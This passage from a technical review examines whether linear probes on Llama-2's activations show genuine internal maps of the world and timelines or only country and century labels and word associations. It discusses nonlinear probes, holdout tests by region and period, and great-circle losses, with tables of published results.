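An experiment by Altmeyer and colleagues seems to show the opposite. They used the places in Gurnee and Tegmark's world file that were in ten countries at the top of the world football ranking. They fed the data on each place, along with many columns of random numbers, into a small, untrained neural network. A ridge probe on the network's hidden layer then placed new locations on a recognisable, if imperfect, world map. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that such patterns are neither surprising nor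 a sign of intelligence.

But the inputs to their network included the coordinates themselves, with noise equivalent to a few degrees of error. The experiment shows that random weights can preserve information well enough for a probe to recover it, but not that a probe can construct a map from inputs without coordinates. Llama-2 receives only a name, so a fair test would feed the names to an untrained copy of Llama-2.

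### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe can only multiply the numbers in an activation by fixed weights and add them up. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) trained language models on descriptions of local surroundings and then probed them for the positions of points of interest. A linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.97 for one axis and 0.99 for the other. But when it had to predict the distance between two points from their combined activations, R² was only 0.20. Distance involves squares and a square root, so a weighted sum cannot compute it even from perfect coordinates.

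Gurnee and Tegmark compared their linear probes with small neural networks of 256 hidden units. Such a network has about a million weights for the 7B model and two million for the 70B model, over a hundred times as many as the linear probe. The table gives the network's R² minus the linear probe's:

| Dataset | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | +0.016 | +0.020 | +0.015 |
| United States | +0.020 | −0.001 | +0.005 |
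| New York City | −0.015 | −0.007 | −0.047 |
| Historical figures | −0.010 | +0.014 | +0.004 |
| Art and entertainment | −0.042 | +0.002 | −0.001 |
| Headlines | −0.097 | +0.011 | −0.007 |

The network never gains more than 0.02 over the linear probe, and it does worse in half of the 18 comparisons. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, or at least that a linear probe can decode them. It also counts against the idea that probe capacity produces the map, since a hundred times more capacity barely improves the score.

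A network of this kind can imitate any linear probe, so its 0.097 lower score on headlines must come from overfitting or poor training. A better-tuned network might have shown a larger advantage over the linear probe than these figures do. The world map is also the only dataset on which the network beat the linear probe for every model. The network explained 13% to 19% of the variance that the linear probe left unexplained there, although the gains are small next to an R² of about 0.9.

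### Probes with fewer weights

Another check is to give the probe fewer weights. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes on only the largest principal components of the activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. These probes had two to three orders of magnitude fewer weights than the original ones. Finding the components doesn't use any coordinates or dates, so the correct answers cannot influence which directions rank highest.

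As Gurnee and Tegmark added components, the Spearman correlation rose much faster than R². A probe with few weights can put places or dates roughly in order, but it needs many more to get the degrees and years right. They infer that the model explicitly represents space and time, since these features account for enough variance to appear among the top dozen components. They think the extra weights are needed to convert the model's own coordinate system into latitude, longitude and years. The probes need more than two or three components because the first few mostly separated types of entity.

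A probe can get a high Spearman correlation without ordering places precisely. If it sorted places into five equally full bands from south to north and ordered them at random within each band, the correlation would be 0.96. So these probes are evidence for a coarse ordering in the model's main directions of variation, but not necessarily for a detailed one.

Barenholtz reduced the activations to 300 components, which leaves roughly a hundred training names per weight. For Llama-2-7B, R² fell from 0.88 to 0.86 for latitude, from 0.88 to 0.87 for longitude and from 0.78 to 0.76 for year of death. The drop was larger among places in the same country, where the correlation between predicted and true latitude fell from 0.35 to 0.29.

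This test also addresses whether larger models score higher only because their probes have more weights, which Godey and colleagues could not settle by duplicating activations. With 300 components for both models, the probes are the same size, and Llama-2-7B still scores 0.12 higher than Pythia-2.8B for latitude and 0.09 higher for longitude, the same gaps as with the full activations.

### A contrary result from smaller models

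Chen and colleagues found that nonlinear probes consistently beat linear ones on DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, which have 1.5 and 1.3 billion parameters. They tried probes of different widths and depths on every layer of each model. The error dropped sharply as they added units to the probe, then levelled off, and adding probe layers helped up to about three. The improvement was larger for GPT-Neo. They note that this contradicts Gurnee and Tegmark's results.

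The two experiments differ in several ways that could each produce the disagreement:

- **Models.** Gurnee and Tegmark compared linear and nonlinear probes only on Llama-2. Smaller models trained on less text may store locations in a less orderly way, so that a straight line fits them worse.
- **Activations.** Chen and colleagues averaged the activations of all the tokens in a prompt that asks for a city's latitude and longitude. The average mixes the last token of the name, where the model has assembled the whole name, with earlier fragments and with the words of the prompt.
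- **Names.** To tell apart cities that share a name, they added the administrative district, as in "London, Ontario". Many cities share a district, so a probe can learn where Ontario is from some cities and apply it to others. A larger probe has more room to store hundreds of such districts.
- **Fitting.** Their linear probe for squared error had no penalty on its weights. Their comparison of nonlinear probes used a different measure of error, based on distances on the globe.

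The shared district names are the most worrying difference, because they recreate the conditions under which Hewitt and Liang's networks memorised random tags. Gurnee and Tegmark had reworded names of this form. Chen and colleagues' result is good evidence that a linear probe can miss information about location in some models, but weak evidence that the nonlinear probe found a better map in the model, because they ran no control for memorisation. They respond to the concern about overfitting by editing the activations and watching the model's output, which tests whether the model uses the information.

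### Longitude and the shape of the Earth

Part of the problem is that the probes predict latitude and longitude, and squared error in these coordinates doesn't match distance on the globe. If a place lies on the equator at 179° east and the probe puts it at 179° west, the prediction is off by about 222 km, but the longitudes differ by 358 degrees, so the squared error is 128,164. An equally large miss along the equator that doesn't cross the 180° meridian has a squared error of 4. Squared error also counts a degree of longitude the same everywhere, although ten degrees span about 1,110 km at the equator and only about 555 km at the latitude of Oslo.

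Chen and colleagues replaced squared error with the great-circle distance, which is the shortest distance over the Earth's surface. The haversine formula gives it from the two latitudes and longitudes:

h = sin²(Δlat/2) + cos(lat₁) · cos(lat₂) · sin²(Δlon/2)

distance = 2r · arcsin(√h)

Here r is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km, and Δ marks the difference between the true and the predicted value. In the example on the equator, Δlat is 0 and Δlon is 358°. The sine of 179° equals the sine of 1°, so the formula gives 222 km, with no jump at the 180° meridian. The two cosines make differences in longitude count for less towards the poles.

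The drawback is that no simple formula gives the best weights any more, so Chen and colleagues had to find them by gradient descent, adjusting the weights in many small steps.

Training the probes with a great-circle loss instead of squared error left the pattern across layers unchanged but made the maps look better. With squared error, GPT-Neo's cities formed shapeless blobs, and those in China and Japan overlapped. With the great-circle loss, each country's cities clustered in the right region, and the outlines of the United States and China became faintly visible. When Chen and colleagues used the probes to edit DeBERTa's activations, the great-circle probes also raised a country classifier's accuracy by 0.025 more than the squared-error probes did.

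The researchers suggest that this could be even more conclusive evidence that the model learned the geometry of the world. But they supplied that geometry themselves by putting the formula for a sphere in the loss. The improvement shows that probes trained with squared error had missed some of the information in the activations. A simpler remedy would be to predict each place's three-dimensional coordinates on a globe, which have no jump at 180° and could still be fitted with ridge regression.

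### What remains of the objection

Information about where a particular place lies, or when a particular person died, must come from the language model rather than the probe. The probe is tested on names that were not in its training data. A probe with the same number of weights does far worse on the model's unprocessed token vectors, and accuracy drops little when Barenholtz removes more than 90% of the probe's weights.

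The probe may still supply the layout of the map. Gurnee and Tegmark accept a mild form of this objection when they write that their probes seem to memorise the conversion from the model's coordinates to human ones. The stronger form is that the model has no coordinates and represents only which country a place is in, while the probe supplies each country's position.

None of the checks on capacity rules this out. Adding up one number per country is a linear operation, so a nonlinear probe would have no advantage. Even 300 components could be enough, because that allows a weight for each of the 273 countries and territories in Barenholtz's test set. A dozen components could not hold a separate position for every country, but probes with so few components recover the order of places much better than their coordinates.

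## Does the probe read position, or only country and century?

Gurnee and Tegmark describe a way in which their own map could mislead. They expect a language model to have a feature for each country, which is on for places in that country and off for all other places. If the directions of these features are almost at right angles to one another, a probe can build latitude out of them. It adds up the country directions, each multiplied by that country's average latitude:

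w = lat₁a₁ + lat₂a₂ + lat₃a₃ + …

Here a₁ is the direction for "is in country 1" and lat₁ is that country's average latitude. For a place in France, only the French feature is on, so the probe predicts the average latitude of France. A second set of weights does the same for longitude, so the probe puts every French place at one spot in the middle of the country. The result would look like a world map even though the model stored no positions. A probe could predict dates from century features in the same way.

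### How far country alone can go

Suppose three countries have average latitudes of 0, 30 and 60 degrees. Each has two places, one 3 degrees south of the average and one 3 degrees north. Each place's activation holds three numbers, one per country, with a 1 for the country it is in and a 0 for the other two. A probe with weights of 0, 30 and 60 predicts the country's average latitude for every place.

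The true latitudes have a mean of 30 and a variance of 609. Every prediction is off by 3 degrees, so the average squared error is 9, and R² is 1 − 9/609, or about 0.985. But the probe gives both places in a country the same latitude, so its predictions don't show which one is further north.

Using the released data for world places, Barenholtz predicted each test place's coordinates by averaging those of the training places in its true country. This gave an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, above the 0.911 of the best linear probe. Knowing each place's country is therefore enough to beat every published map, so a high R² on world places does not show that the model stores anything finer than country.

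Within-group correlation can test whether the probe distinguishes places in the same country. Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the true values and the predictions, then correlated the remainders. The country oracle scores 0 because it predicts the same position for every place in a country. The Llama-2-7B probe scores 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Within continents, its latitude correlation is 0.80, but the country oracle reaches 0.92, so most of that correlation could come from country information alone.

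A low correlation within countries could mean that the model stores little besides the country, or that it stores a real position with a large error. Only 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries, so a place is typically about 20% of the overall standard deviation away from its country's average. The probe's typical error is about 35% of the overall standard deviation, so it will often put two places in one country in the wrong order.

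To estimate how a blurred map would score, suppose the model stores each place's true latitude plus a random error unrelated to the place. Let e be the variance of the error divided by the variance of the true latitudes. The best linear probe then has an R² of 1/(1 + e), so Llama-2-7B's score of 0.88 implies that e is about 0.136. If a share s of the true variance lies within countries, the probe's correlation with true latitude within countries is √(s/(s + e)), which is 0.48 for s = 0.04. The table compares such estimates with Barenholtz's measurements, including those for historical figures, who are grouped by century.

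| Within-group correlation | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct country or century only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B, measured | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B, if it were a blurred map or timeline | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Pythia-2.8B, measured | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Pythia-2.8B, if it were a blurred map or timeline | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

For places, both models' predictions contain some information about position inside a country, but less than evenly blurred coordinates would contain at the same R². This is expected if part of the score comes from recognising the country. For years of death, the measured correlations match those of a blurred timeline, so their low values are not evidence that the models store only centuries.

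Barenholtz also replaced each prediction with the average prediction for all test places in the same country. R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and to 0.94 for longitude, so most of the variation in the probe's predictions within a country is error.

### What remains after removing the country

A more direct test is to remove the country from the activations and check whether any information about position is left. Barenholtz coded each place's country as a list of zeros with a single 1, fitted a ridge regression that predicts the activation from this code, and subtracted the prediction. This roughly subtracts each country's average activation. Removing the country took out a fifth to a quarter of the variance in the activations for places. For historical figures, removing the century took out less than 4%.

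New probes fitted to what remained had an R² of 0.01 or less for latitude, longitude and year of death. But the new probe on Llama-2-7B ordered places within countries better than the original probe, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. For Pythia-2.8B, these correlations were 0.47 and 0.49. Correlations within centuries changed little, and were 0.13 for Llama-2-7B and 0.09 for Pythia-2.8B.

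In the example with three countries, a probe can have an R² near 0 and still order places well. Suppose the activation has a fourth number, −1 for the southern place in each country and 1 for the northern one. Subtracting the country averages sets the first three numbers to 0 and leaves the fourth unchanged. The new probe can then separate north from south but not one country from another, so it predicts 27 degrees for every southern place and 33 for every northern one.

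| Probe | Predictions for places at −3, 3, 27, 33, 57 and 63 degrees | R² | Correlation within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country only | 0, 0, 30, 30, 60, 60 | 0.985 | 0 |
| Country removed | 27, 33, 27, 33, 27, 33 | 0.015 | 1 |

In the real data, variation within countries makes up 4% of the variance in latitude. A correlation of 0.55 explains about 30% of that, or roughly 1% of the total.

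The fall in R² to almost 0 therefore doesn't show that the model stores only countries. It would happen even if the model had a perfect scale of latitude, because subtracting country averages from it removes 96% of its variance. The correlations of 0.55 and 0.53 are the informative result. They are probably higher than the original probe's because a probe reduces its squared error mainly by getting the countries right. Training therefore gave the original probe weights that separate countries, even where those weights added noise within them. Once the country averages were subtracted, only the differences within countries were left to fit.

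So the activations hold more than the country, but the extra information may still consist of labels, such as the state or province. State features would order places within the United States as country features order places in the world. The input sometimes includes the label, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". The correlation also pools all countries, so large countries with many places in the dataset, such as the United States, probably account for most of it. Gurnee and Tegmark concede that the model could have a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that does not follow country borders.

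Every place in their United States dataset has the same country, so country labels could not produce the R² of 0.864 that the 70B model's probe reaches. State labels might, since most states are small compared with the whole country, but nobody appears to have published the score of an oracle that predicts each place's location from its state's average. In New York City, where the probes do no better than predictions based on spelling, the equivalent labels are boroughs.

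Models' own answers also get worse at finer scales. *GPSBench* (2026) tests whether models can name the place at given coordinates. Models named the right country 59% to 97% of the time, the right province or state 26% to 73%, and the right city 1% to 23%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on countries and 23% on cities. When models missed the city, they still named the right country about 80% of the time. This pattern fits a model that stores labels for country, province and city, but it also fits one that stores approximate coordinates, since an error of 50 km usually changes the city and rarely the country.

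### How coarse is a century?

Years of death need separate treatment because a century is small compared with the range of the data. Barenholtz found that 99.6% of the variance in year of death lies between centuries and concluded that a probe with a higher R² is better at placing people in the right century.

The 99.6% follows from how narrow a century is compared with the spread of all the dates. If deaths are spread evenly over 100 years, their standard deviation is 100/√12, or about 29 years. Across all centuries, the standard deviation is about 480 years for most of the figures and about 400 for the rest. The square of 29/480 is about 0.4%, which is the share of the variance that lies within centuries. Any improvement in R² must therefore come almost entirely from differences between centuries, whether the model stores labels or a smooth timeline.

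A probe that recovered only the correct century would still give a fairly fine timeline. Always guessing the middle of that century would give a median error of about 25 years in a range of nearly 2,800. The median error is 95 years for Llama-2-7B's probe and 133 for Pythia-2.8B's, so even Llama-2-7B's probe must often miss the century.

The size of the Llama-2-7B probe's errors suggests that it distinguishes dates within an era, although era labels alone could match its R². Barenholtz split the historical figures into three eras, before 500, from 500 to 1400 and after 1400. The era alone gives an R² of 0.80, slightly more than the probe's 0.78. But about three fifths of the figures died after 1400, spread fairly evenly over some 600 years, so a probe that predicted the middle of that era would miss their dates by a median of about 150 years. Llama-2-7B's median error for all the figures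 is well below that.

Barenholtz did not test the datasets of artworks and headlines, which cover much shorter periods. If the artworks were spread evenly over their 70 years, the 70B model's R² of 0.885 would mean a typical error of about 7 years, compared with about 13 for a perfect century label. The headlines all come from the same century, so a century label cannot help date them, yet the R² of 0.746 corresponds to a typical error of roughly a year and a half. Labels for decades or single years could still explain these results, but the finer the labels, the more the dispute is about whether the model itself puts them in order rather than about precision.

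### Between labels and coordinates

Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture an answer between the two, in which the model stores reference points at several scales and represents each place as a weighted combination of the nearest ones. In the example, a place at 36 degrees could have a weight of 0.8 on the country at 30 and 0.2 on the country at 60, since 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 36. A place would then belong to each country to some degree, and a linear probe could read its position from the combination. They expect larger models to add more reference points, down to neighbourhoods in cities, but they did not test the conjecture.

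*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between presence-coding and value-coding features. A presence-coding feature records whether something is true, such as whether a token is the word "cat", and the directions for different categories need not have any particular arrangement. A value-coding feature is a number, such as a coordinate, that a linear function can read. This definition does not settle the dispute, because country labels meet it too. In the example above, a linear function reads latitude from three labels with an R² of 0.985.

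Prieto and colleagues found a clearer case of real coordinates. They trained a small network on pairs of the 1,000 most populous US cities to give their relative direction, for instance that Seattle is north-west of Denver. A linear probe then predicted the coordinates of cities left out of its training with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the directions the probe had found in the network's activations lowered the network's accuracy only from 98% to 93%. Removing just those directions lowered it to 22%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four quadrants.

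Here the network computes with the coordinates, and the researchers never gave it labels for states or regions. But they designed the task so that subtracting coordinates would solve it. Predicting the next word rarely requires subtracting coordinates, so the result shows that networks can learn a map from relations between places, but not that language models do.

### Do cities and landmarks share one scale?

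Gurnee and Tegmark raise a similar worry about entity types. The model might store the latitude of cities along one direction and the latitude of landmarks along another, at right angles to the first. A probe trained on both types could add the two directions and read every latitude correctly, even if the model had no common scale for latitude.

To test this, they trained probes with one type left out at a time. If the model used a separate direction for landmarks, a probe trained without landmarks would not learn to use it, so it should do little better than chance on them. The table gives the proximity error for the 70B model, averaged over the types left out. The last column is the share of the probe's lead over chance that it loses when a type is left out.

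| Dataset | Type included in training | Type left out | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.113 | 0.147 | 9% |
| United States | 0.173 | 0.203 | 9% |
| New York City | 0.266 | 0.322 | 24% |
| Historical figures | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0% |
| Art and entertainment | 0.159 | 0.271 | 33% |
| Headlines | 0.144 | 0.219 | 21% |

For places and historical figures, the scales are clearly shared in at least one direction. Gurnee and Tegmark never left out a type that made up most of a dataset, such as cities and other populated places in the world data or songs in the entertainment data. Their test therefore shows that a probe trained mostly on cities works for landmarks, but it doesn't show whether a probe trained on landmarks works for cities.

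They name art and entertainment as the main exception, although the scores for headlines and New York also drop a good deal. They note that the Spearman correlation for artworks stays high even when the type is left out of training, so the probe still puts the works in roughly the right order but gets the dates wrong. They attribute this to the types being unevenly distributed in time. If the songs in the training data are on average newer than the books, for example, the probe can use the difference between songs and books as a clue to the date. That clue could shift all the predictions for films, which are not in the training data, by several years. A shift keeps the films in order but raises the proximity error, because the predictions for other works then fall closer to a film's true year.

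Films, songs and books may share a direction for time but start from different points along it. This is plausible because the largest principal components of the activations mostly separate types of entity. Gurnee and Tegmark could have checked it by subtracting the average error for each type left out of training and scoring the predictions again.

A probe could pass this test by reading only the country. A French city and a French cathedral both have the feature "is in France", so a probe trained on cities would place the cathedral in France even if the model didn't represent coordinates. To rule this out, researchers have to leave every place in France out of the training data.

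## Do the probes work for regions and periods left out of training?

A random split puts about a fifth of French places in the test set and the rest in the training set, and it divides the people of each century the same way. As Barenholtz points out, this tests a probe only on new names from regions and periods that are also in the training data.

Ecologists face the same problem because nearby sites tend to have similar wildlife, so a model can look accurate on randomly chosen sites just because its training data include their neighbours. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, recommend testing on whole regions, periods or groups left out of training. In their simulations and case studies, random splits underestimated the models' errors. But they warn that leaving out a block can force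 a model to predict under conditions unlike any in its training data, so the test understates how well it predicts within the range of those data.

A probe interpolates when it fills a gap in its training data, for example by dating people from the fourteenth century after training on the thirteenth and fifteenth. It extrapolates when the missing group lies at the edge of the data, such as the most recent century. For places, leaving out Switzerland requires interpolation because its neighbours stay in the training data. Leaving out the Americas requires extrapolation in longitude because it removes almost all places west of the Azores, apart from some Pacific islands.

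These tests leave a group out of the probe's training data only, so Llama-2 learned from texts about France even when the probe did not. Chu and colleagues instead withheld parts of Los Angeles and London from the language models' extra training, then asked the models to describe locations there. Their test measures whether a model can fill gaps in its own knowledge, whereas a block holdout for a probe measures whether the model arranges the places it already knows on a common scale.

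### Leaving out one country or century

Gurnee and Tegmark fitted a series of probes, each with one block of names left out of training. Depending on the dataset, a block was a country, US state, New York borough, century, decade or year. They compared the proximity error on the left-out block with the error on test names from the same block under the ordinary split. The table gives the averages over all blocks for the 70B model. The last column is again the share of the probe's advantage over chance (an error of 0.5) that it loses when the block is left out.

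| Dataset | Block | Block in training | Block left out | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 22% |
| United States | State | 0.121 | 0.188 | 18% |
| New York City | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 72% |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 1% |
| Art and entertainment | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 4% |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 6% |

Leaving a period out of training barely affects the probes' date predictions, but leaving out a country or state clearly makes their location predictions worse. In New York, the probe loses most of its advantage.

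Gurnee and Tegmark describe the results as clearly better than random, but a probe can beat the random score of 0.5 without any information about the missing block. A probe that predicts the midpoint of the timeline for everyone in the missing block has an average proximity error of about 0.38 if the true dates are evenly spread and the other predictions are accurate. The scores for dates are far below that, so these probes do interpolate. The averages are weak evidence about extrapolation, since only two of the thirty centuries lie at the ends of the timeline.

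Larger models reduce the probes' error on periods left out of training, but barely reduce it on places left out. For headlines from a left-out year, the error falls from 0.264 for the 7B model to 0.200 for the 70B model. For places in a left-out state, it is 0.192 for the 7B model, 0.189 for the 13B model and 0.188 for the 70B model. The error for states included in training does fall, from 0.144 to 0.121. The larger models' extra accuracy on US places therefore seems to depend on details that the probe has to learn state by state.

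Gurnee and Tegmark also plotted the predictions for each country and state left out of training. The probes generally put the missing region in the right direction but not in the right place. The researchers take this as weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert the model's coordinates into human ones.

If this reading is right, the model's map is uneven, and latitude and longitude are not simple linear features of the activations. If the model stored them along two directions, perhaps stretched, rotated or shifted, the same six numbers would convert positions along those directions into degrees everywhere. A probe that had found the directions would need only three places that don't lie on one line to determine all six numbers, and it would have nothing to memorise. Memorising matters only if the conversion differs from region to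 region, so that what the probe learns in Europe doesn't carry over to Africa.

The probe gets the directions right for missing countries, which also counts against the simplest form of the country-label explanation. If every country had its own label, unrelated to the others, the probe could not distinguish one missing country from another and would put them all near the average of its training data. But labels can overlap: Portugal shares a continent, a climate and a family of languages with countries that stay in the training data, and features for these could put it roughly in south-western Europe even if the model stored no coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark could not rule out such a hierarchy of features.

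### Leaving out a continent or an era

Barenholtz ran a harder test on Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, leaving out one of five continents or one of five blocks of death years. Each block contains about 7,000 people, and the continents range from 2,406 places in Africa to 9,953 in the Americas. Barenholtz chose the layer in advance so that the left-out group could not influence the choice, using layer 19, 60% of the way through Llama-2-7B.

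The results for Llama-2-7B were much worse than with random splits of the same data:

| Target | R², random split | R², whole groups left out |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude | 0.89 | −0.22 |
| Longitude | 0.89 | −0.64 |
| Year of death | 0.78 | 0.19 |

Each figure in the last column is one R² for the pooled predictions from all five holdouts. Barenholtz pooled them because the true values within one continent or period vary so little that even modest errors would make a separate R² strongly negative.

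A negative R² normally means that a probe does worse than guessing the mean, but the mean here includes the group left out of training. A probe with no information about that group could only guess the average of the other groups. With five groups of equal size, that average is 1.25 times as far from the left-out group's average as the overall mean is, so the guess has an R² of −0.5625 (1 − 1.25²) times the share of the variance that lies between groups. For death years, that share is roughly four fifths, which gives an R² of about −0.45, so Llama-2-7B's 0.19 is much better than having no information. For longitude, a rough calculation from the positions and sizes of the continents gives about −0.7, so Llama-2-7B's −0.64 is only slightly better.

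Barenholtz also tested static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector learned from the words that occur near it in text. Two sets of these, GloVe and Word2Vec, did worse than Llama-2-7B on years, with R² values of −0.11 and −0.16. Fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia articles scored −0.27. GloVe and Word2Vec also did worse than Llama-2-7B on places, but the article vectors scored −0.03 for latitude, better than Llama-2-7B, and −0.68 for longitude.

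The table gives the probes' median error in years for each block of deaths left out of training, which shows where they fail. The last column gives an estimate of the error from always guessing the average death year of the other four blocks. It assumes that deaths in the earliest block average about the year 700 and that deaths in each of the other blocks are evenly spread.

| Deaths left out | Llama-2-7B | GloVe | Average of the other blocks |
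|---|---|---|---|
| 935 BC to 1150 | 509 | 644 | about 800 |
| 1151 to 1385 | 133 | 174 | about 190 |
| 1386 to 1599 | 108 | 156 | about 90 |
| 1600 to 1814 | 97 | 183 | about 360 |
| 1815 to 2021 | 337 | 398 | about 630 |

For the three middle blocks, Llama-2-7B's errors of 97 to 133 years are close to its 101 years with random splits. Interpolating across two centuries therefore adds little error, which agrees with Gurnee and Tegmark's result for single centuries. The block from 1386 to 1599 is weak evidence for this, since the average of the other blocks is near 1400 and a probe that always guessed that average would do well. The most convincing block is 1600 to 1814, where guessing the average would miss by about 360 years.

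The probe does badly on the earliest and latest blocks. If it had dated everyone in the last block to 1814, the latest year in its training data, its median error would have been about 100 years instead of 337. Its predictions for that block are probably too early, since the ridge penalty pulls them towards the average. If so, it typically dates someone who died around 1918 to about 1580, which means it fails both to predict dates beyond its training range and to place the latest people near the late end of that range.

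For places, the median errors in degrees for Llama-2-7B were:

| Continent left out | Latitude | Longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 19.5 | 16.9 |
| Americas | 26.6 | 152.5 |
| Asia | 6.5 | 70.3 |
| Europe | 34.4 | 23.6 |
| Oceania | 54.4 | 147.8 |
| None (random split) | 3 | 8 |

The longitude errors are smallest for Africa and Europe, which lie between the Americas and Asia. Places in the Americas are centred on roughly 90° west, so an error of 152.5 degrees to the east would put them at about 60° east, which is probably close to the average longitude of the places left in the training data. Part of the problem is that the probe treats longitude as a straight line rather than a circle, so its errors can exceed 180 degrees, the furthest apart in longitude that two places on a globe can be. Pythia-2.8B's median error for Oceania was 181 degrees.

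### Why the two tests disagree

Both studies used Llama-2-7B, the same names and a layer at the same depth, so a difference in models can't explain why one found moderate losses and the other a collapse. For the 7B model, Gurnee and Tegmark report that proximity error rose from 0.071 to 0.170 for countries left out of training and from 0.129 to 0.133 for centuries left out. The increases were similar for the 70B model.

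One reason is the size of the blocks left out. The world dataset has nearly 40,000 places, and Barenholtz's test set covers 273 countries and territories, so an average country has about 145 places. Leaving one out removes less than 1% of the data and usually keeps all its neighbours. Leaving out the Americas removes about 30% of the places in Barenholtz's test. The probe also did worse with larger blocks in Gurnee and Tegmark's own results. New York has only five boroughs, so leaving one out removes a large part of the map, and the probe lost 72% of its lead there. Many New York locations are also obscure, which could have contributed.

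The other reason is that proximity error and R² treat misses differently. A proximity error of 0.164 means that, on average, about 16% of all predictions land closer to a place than the prediction for that place does. By comparison, Africa holds 7% of the places in Barenholtz's continent test and Asia 22%. So a probe can get this score by putting a country left out of training in the right part of the world but several countries away. R² penalises the same miss by its squared distance in degrees.

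Nobody appears to have scored the two tests in the same way, for example by giving the proximity error for missing continents. Barenholtz notes that larger models might generalise better than Llama-2-7B. But Gurnee and Tegmark's results for missing countries give little reason to expect a large improvement, with errors of 0.170, 0.156 and 0.164 for the 7B, 13B and 70B models.

### Does the model fail, or only the regression?

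A linear probe can misdate the earliest and latest people even if the model stores every date exactly. Suppose a model stores the time since someone's death as one number that goes up by 1 each time the interval doubles. The table shows how a linear probe without a ridge penalty dates each of four people after training on the other three.

| Years since death | Stored number | Predicted when left out | Error |
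|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | −133 | 233 |
| 200 | 2 | 286 | 86 |
| 400 | 3 | 529 | 129 |
| 800 | 4 | 533 | 267 |

The formula 50 × 2ᵃ gives the exact answer from the stored number a, but the linear probe misses by much more at the ends than in the middle, and it puts the most recent death 133 years in the future. All four predictions are in the right order, so the Spearman correlation is 1, but R² for the four is only 0.48.

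Gurnee and Tegmark's reading requires an uneven scale of this kind, which would explain why the errors are largest for the earliest and latest people. It would not explain why the typical prediction for people who died after 1814 is 1580, because a probe on a single rising scale would put them later than everyone else. For the probe to make that error, the direction that separates early from late would have to change from one period to another. This could happen if years lie along a curve, as *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) found.

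*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found a similar result for the mean of a normal distribution. It trained linear probes on a model's activations to recognise particular means from 300 to 700. Each probe worked for means close to the one it was trained to recognise, and did worse the further away the mean was.

A more flexible probe would not necessarily help. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fitted curves to Llama-2-7B's activations for Gurnee and Tegmark's artworks and US places. The artwork curves are made of short pieces joined at 280 points over 70 years, or four per year. These curves can follow a bend that a straight line misses, but if a whole decade were left out of training, about 40 of the pieces would have no data to determine their shape.

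The regression can also pick the wrong features. Roberts and colleagues give the example of a lizard that spread from island to island. A statistical model could predict where it lives from the climate even if climate had no effect on it, because nearby islands have similar climates. The model would fail on a distant archipelago. Likewise, a probe could use features for language or climate instead of a true longitude feature, even if the activations contained one, because those features could reduce the error just as well within the training continents.

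A linear probe can work for a region left out of its training if the model has a real map of the places, as *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) shows. Park trained small transformers on geometry questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them or the angle formed by three. The models saw only random ID numbers for the cities, never their names or coordinates. In one version, the training questions also included 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis. A probe fitted without the Atlantis cities read their coordinates as accurately as those of other cities.

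So a linear probe can pass a block holdout if the model computes with positions. Atlantis is an easy case, though, because it lies between North America and Europe and most of its cities are within about six degrees of its centre. The test required interpolation, so it doesn't show whether the probe would work for a continent left out of training.

Park also added Atlantis to a finished model through extra training on two types of question at a time. The probe's errors were nearly ten times larger when one of the two types was distance. Because the region and the method of fitting the probe were the same, the difference must come from how the model stored the new cities. The model could still learn something about the cities when the probe failed. After extra training on distances alone, it could answer distance questions about Atlantis but could not use the new cities in the other tasks.

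Llama-2's failure on whole continents is evidence against the strong claim that each coordinate lies along one straight direction, which a probe can find from any part of the map and use everywhere else. It is weaker evidence against other kinds of map, because a probe would also fail on a curved or uneven one. Neither study reports the layout inside a missing continent, for instance whether Chile comes out south-west of Brazil when the probe has trained on no American places. This could help distinguish an uneven map, which should roughly preserve such relations, from labels shared with other continents, which would give little reason to expect them.

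## How much of the result do word associations alone give?

Gurnee and Tegmark present their probes' accuracy as evidence that language models learn coherent representations of the real world rather than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics". But word associations alone might be enough to produce that accuracy. Texts that name a Japanese town also tend to mention prefectures, yen and Tokyo, and texts about a medieval bishop mention dioceses and heresy. If the activation for a name reflects the words that usually appear near it, a probe can learn from the training names that Japanese vocabulary goes with a longitude of about 138° east, and then place a new town roughly right. The probe could do this even if the model had memorised only the name's associations and not the town's position.

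Word associations can give a more precise location than country labels, because they vary in strength. A town near a border shares associated words with both countries, so a probe could place it somewhere between their centres.

Static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, can be used to test the objection. No network processes the name before the probe reads its vector, so whatever the probe predicts comes from fixed associations. Barenholtz treats the result as a lower bound on what associations can do, because one vector has to cover every use of a word. For example, "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit".

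### Maps from newspapers and novels

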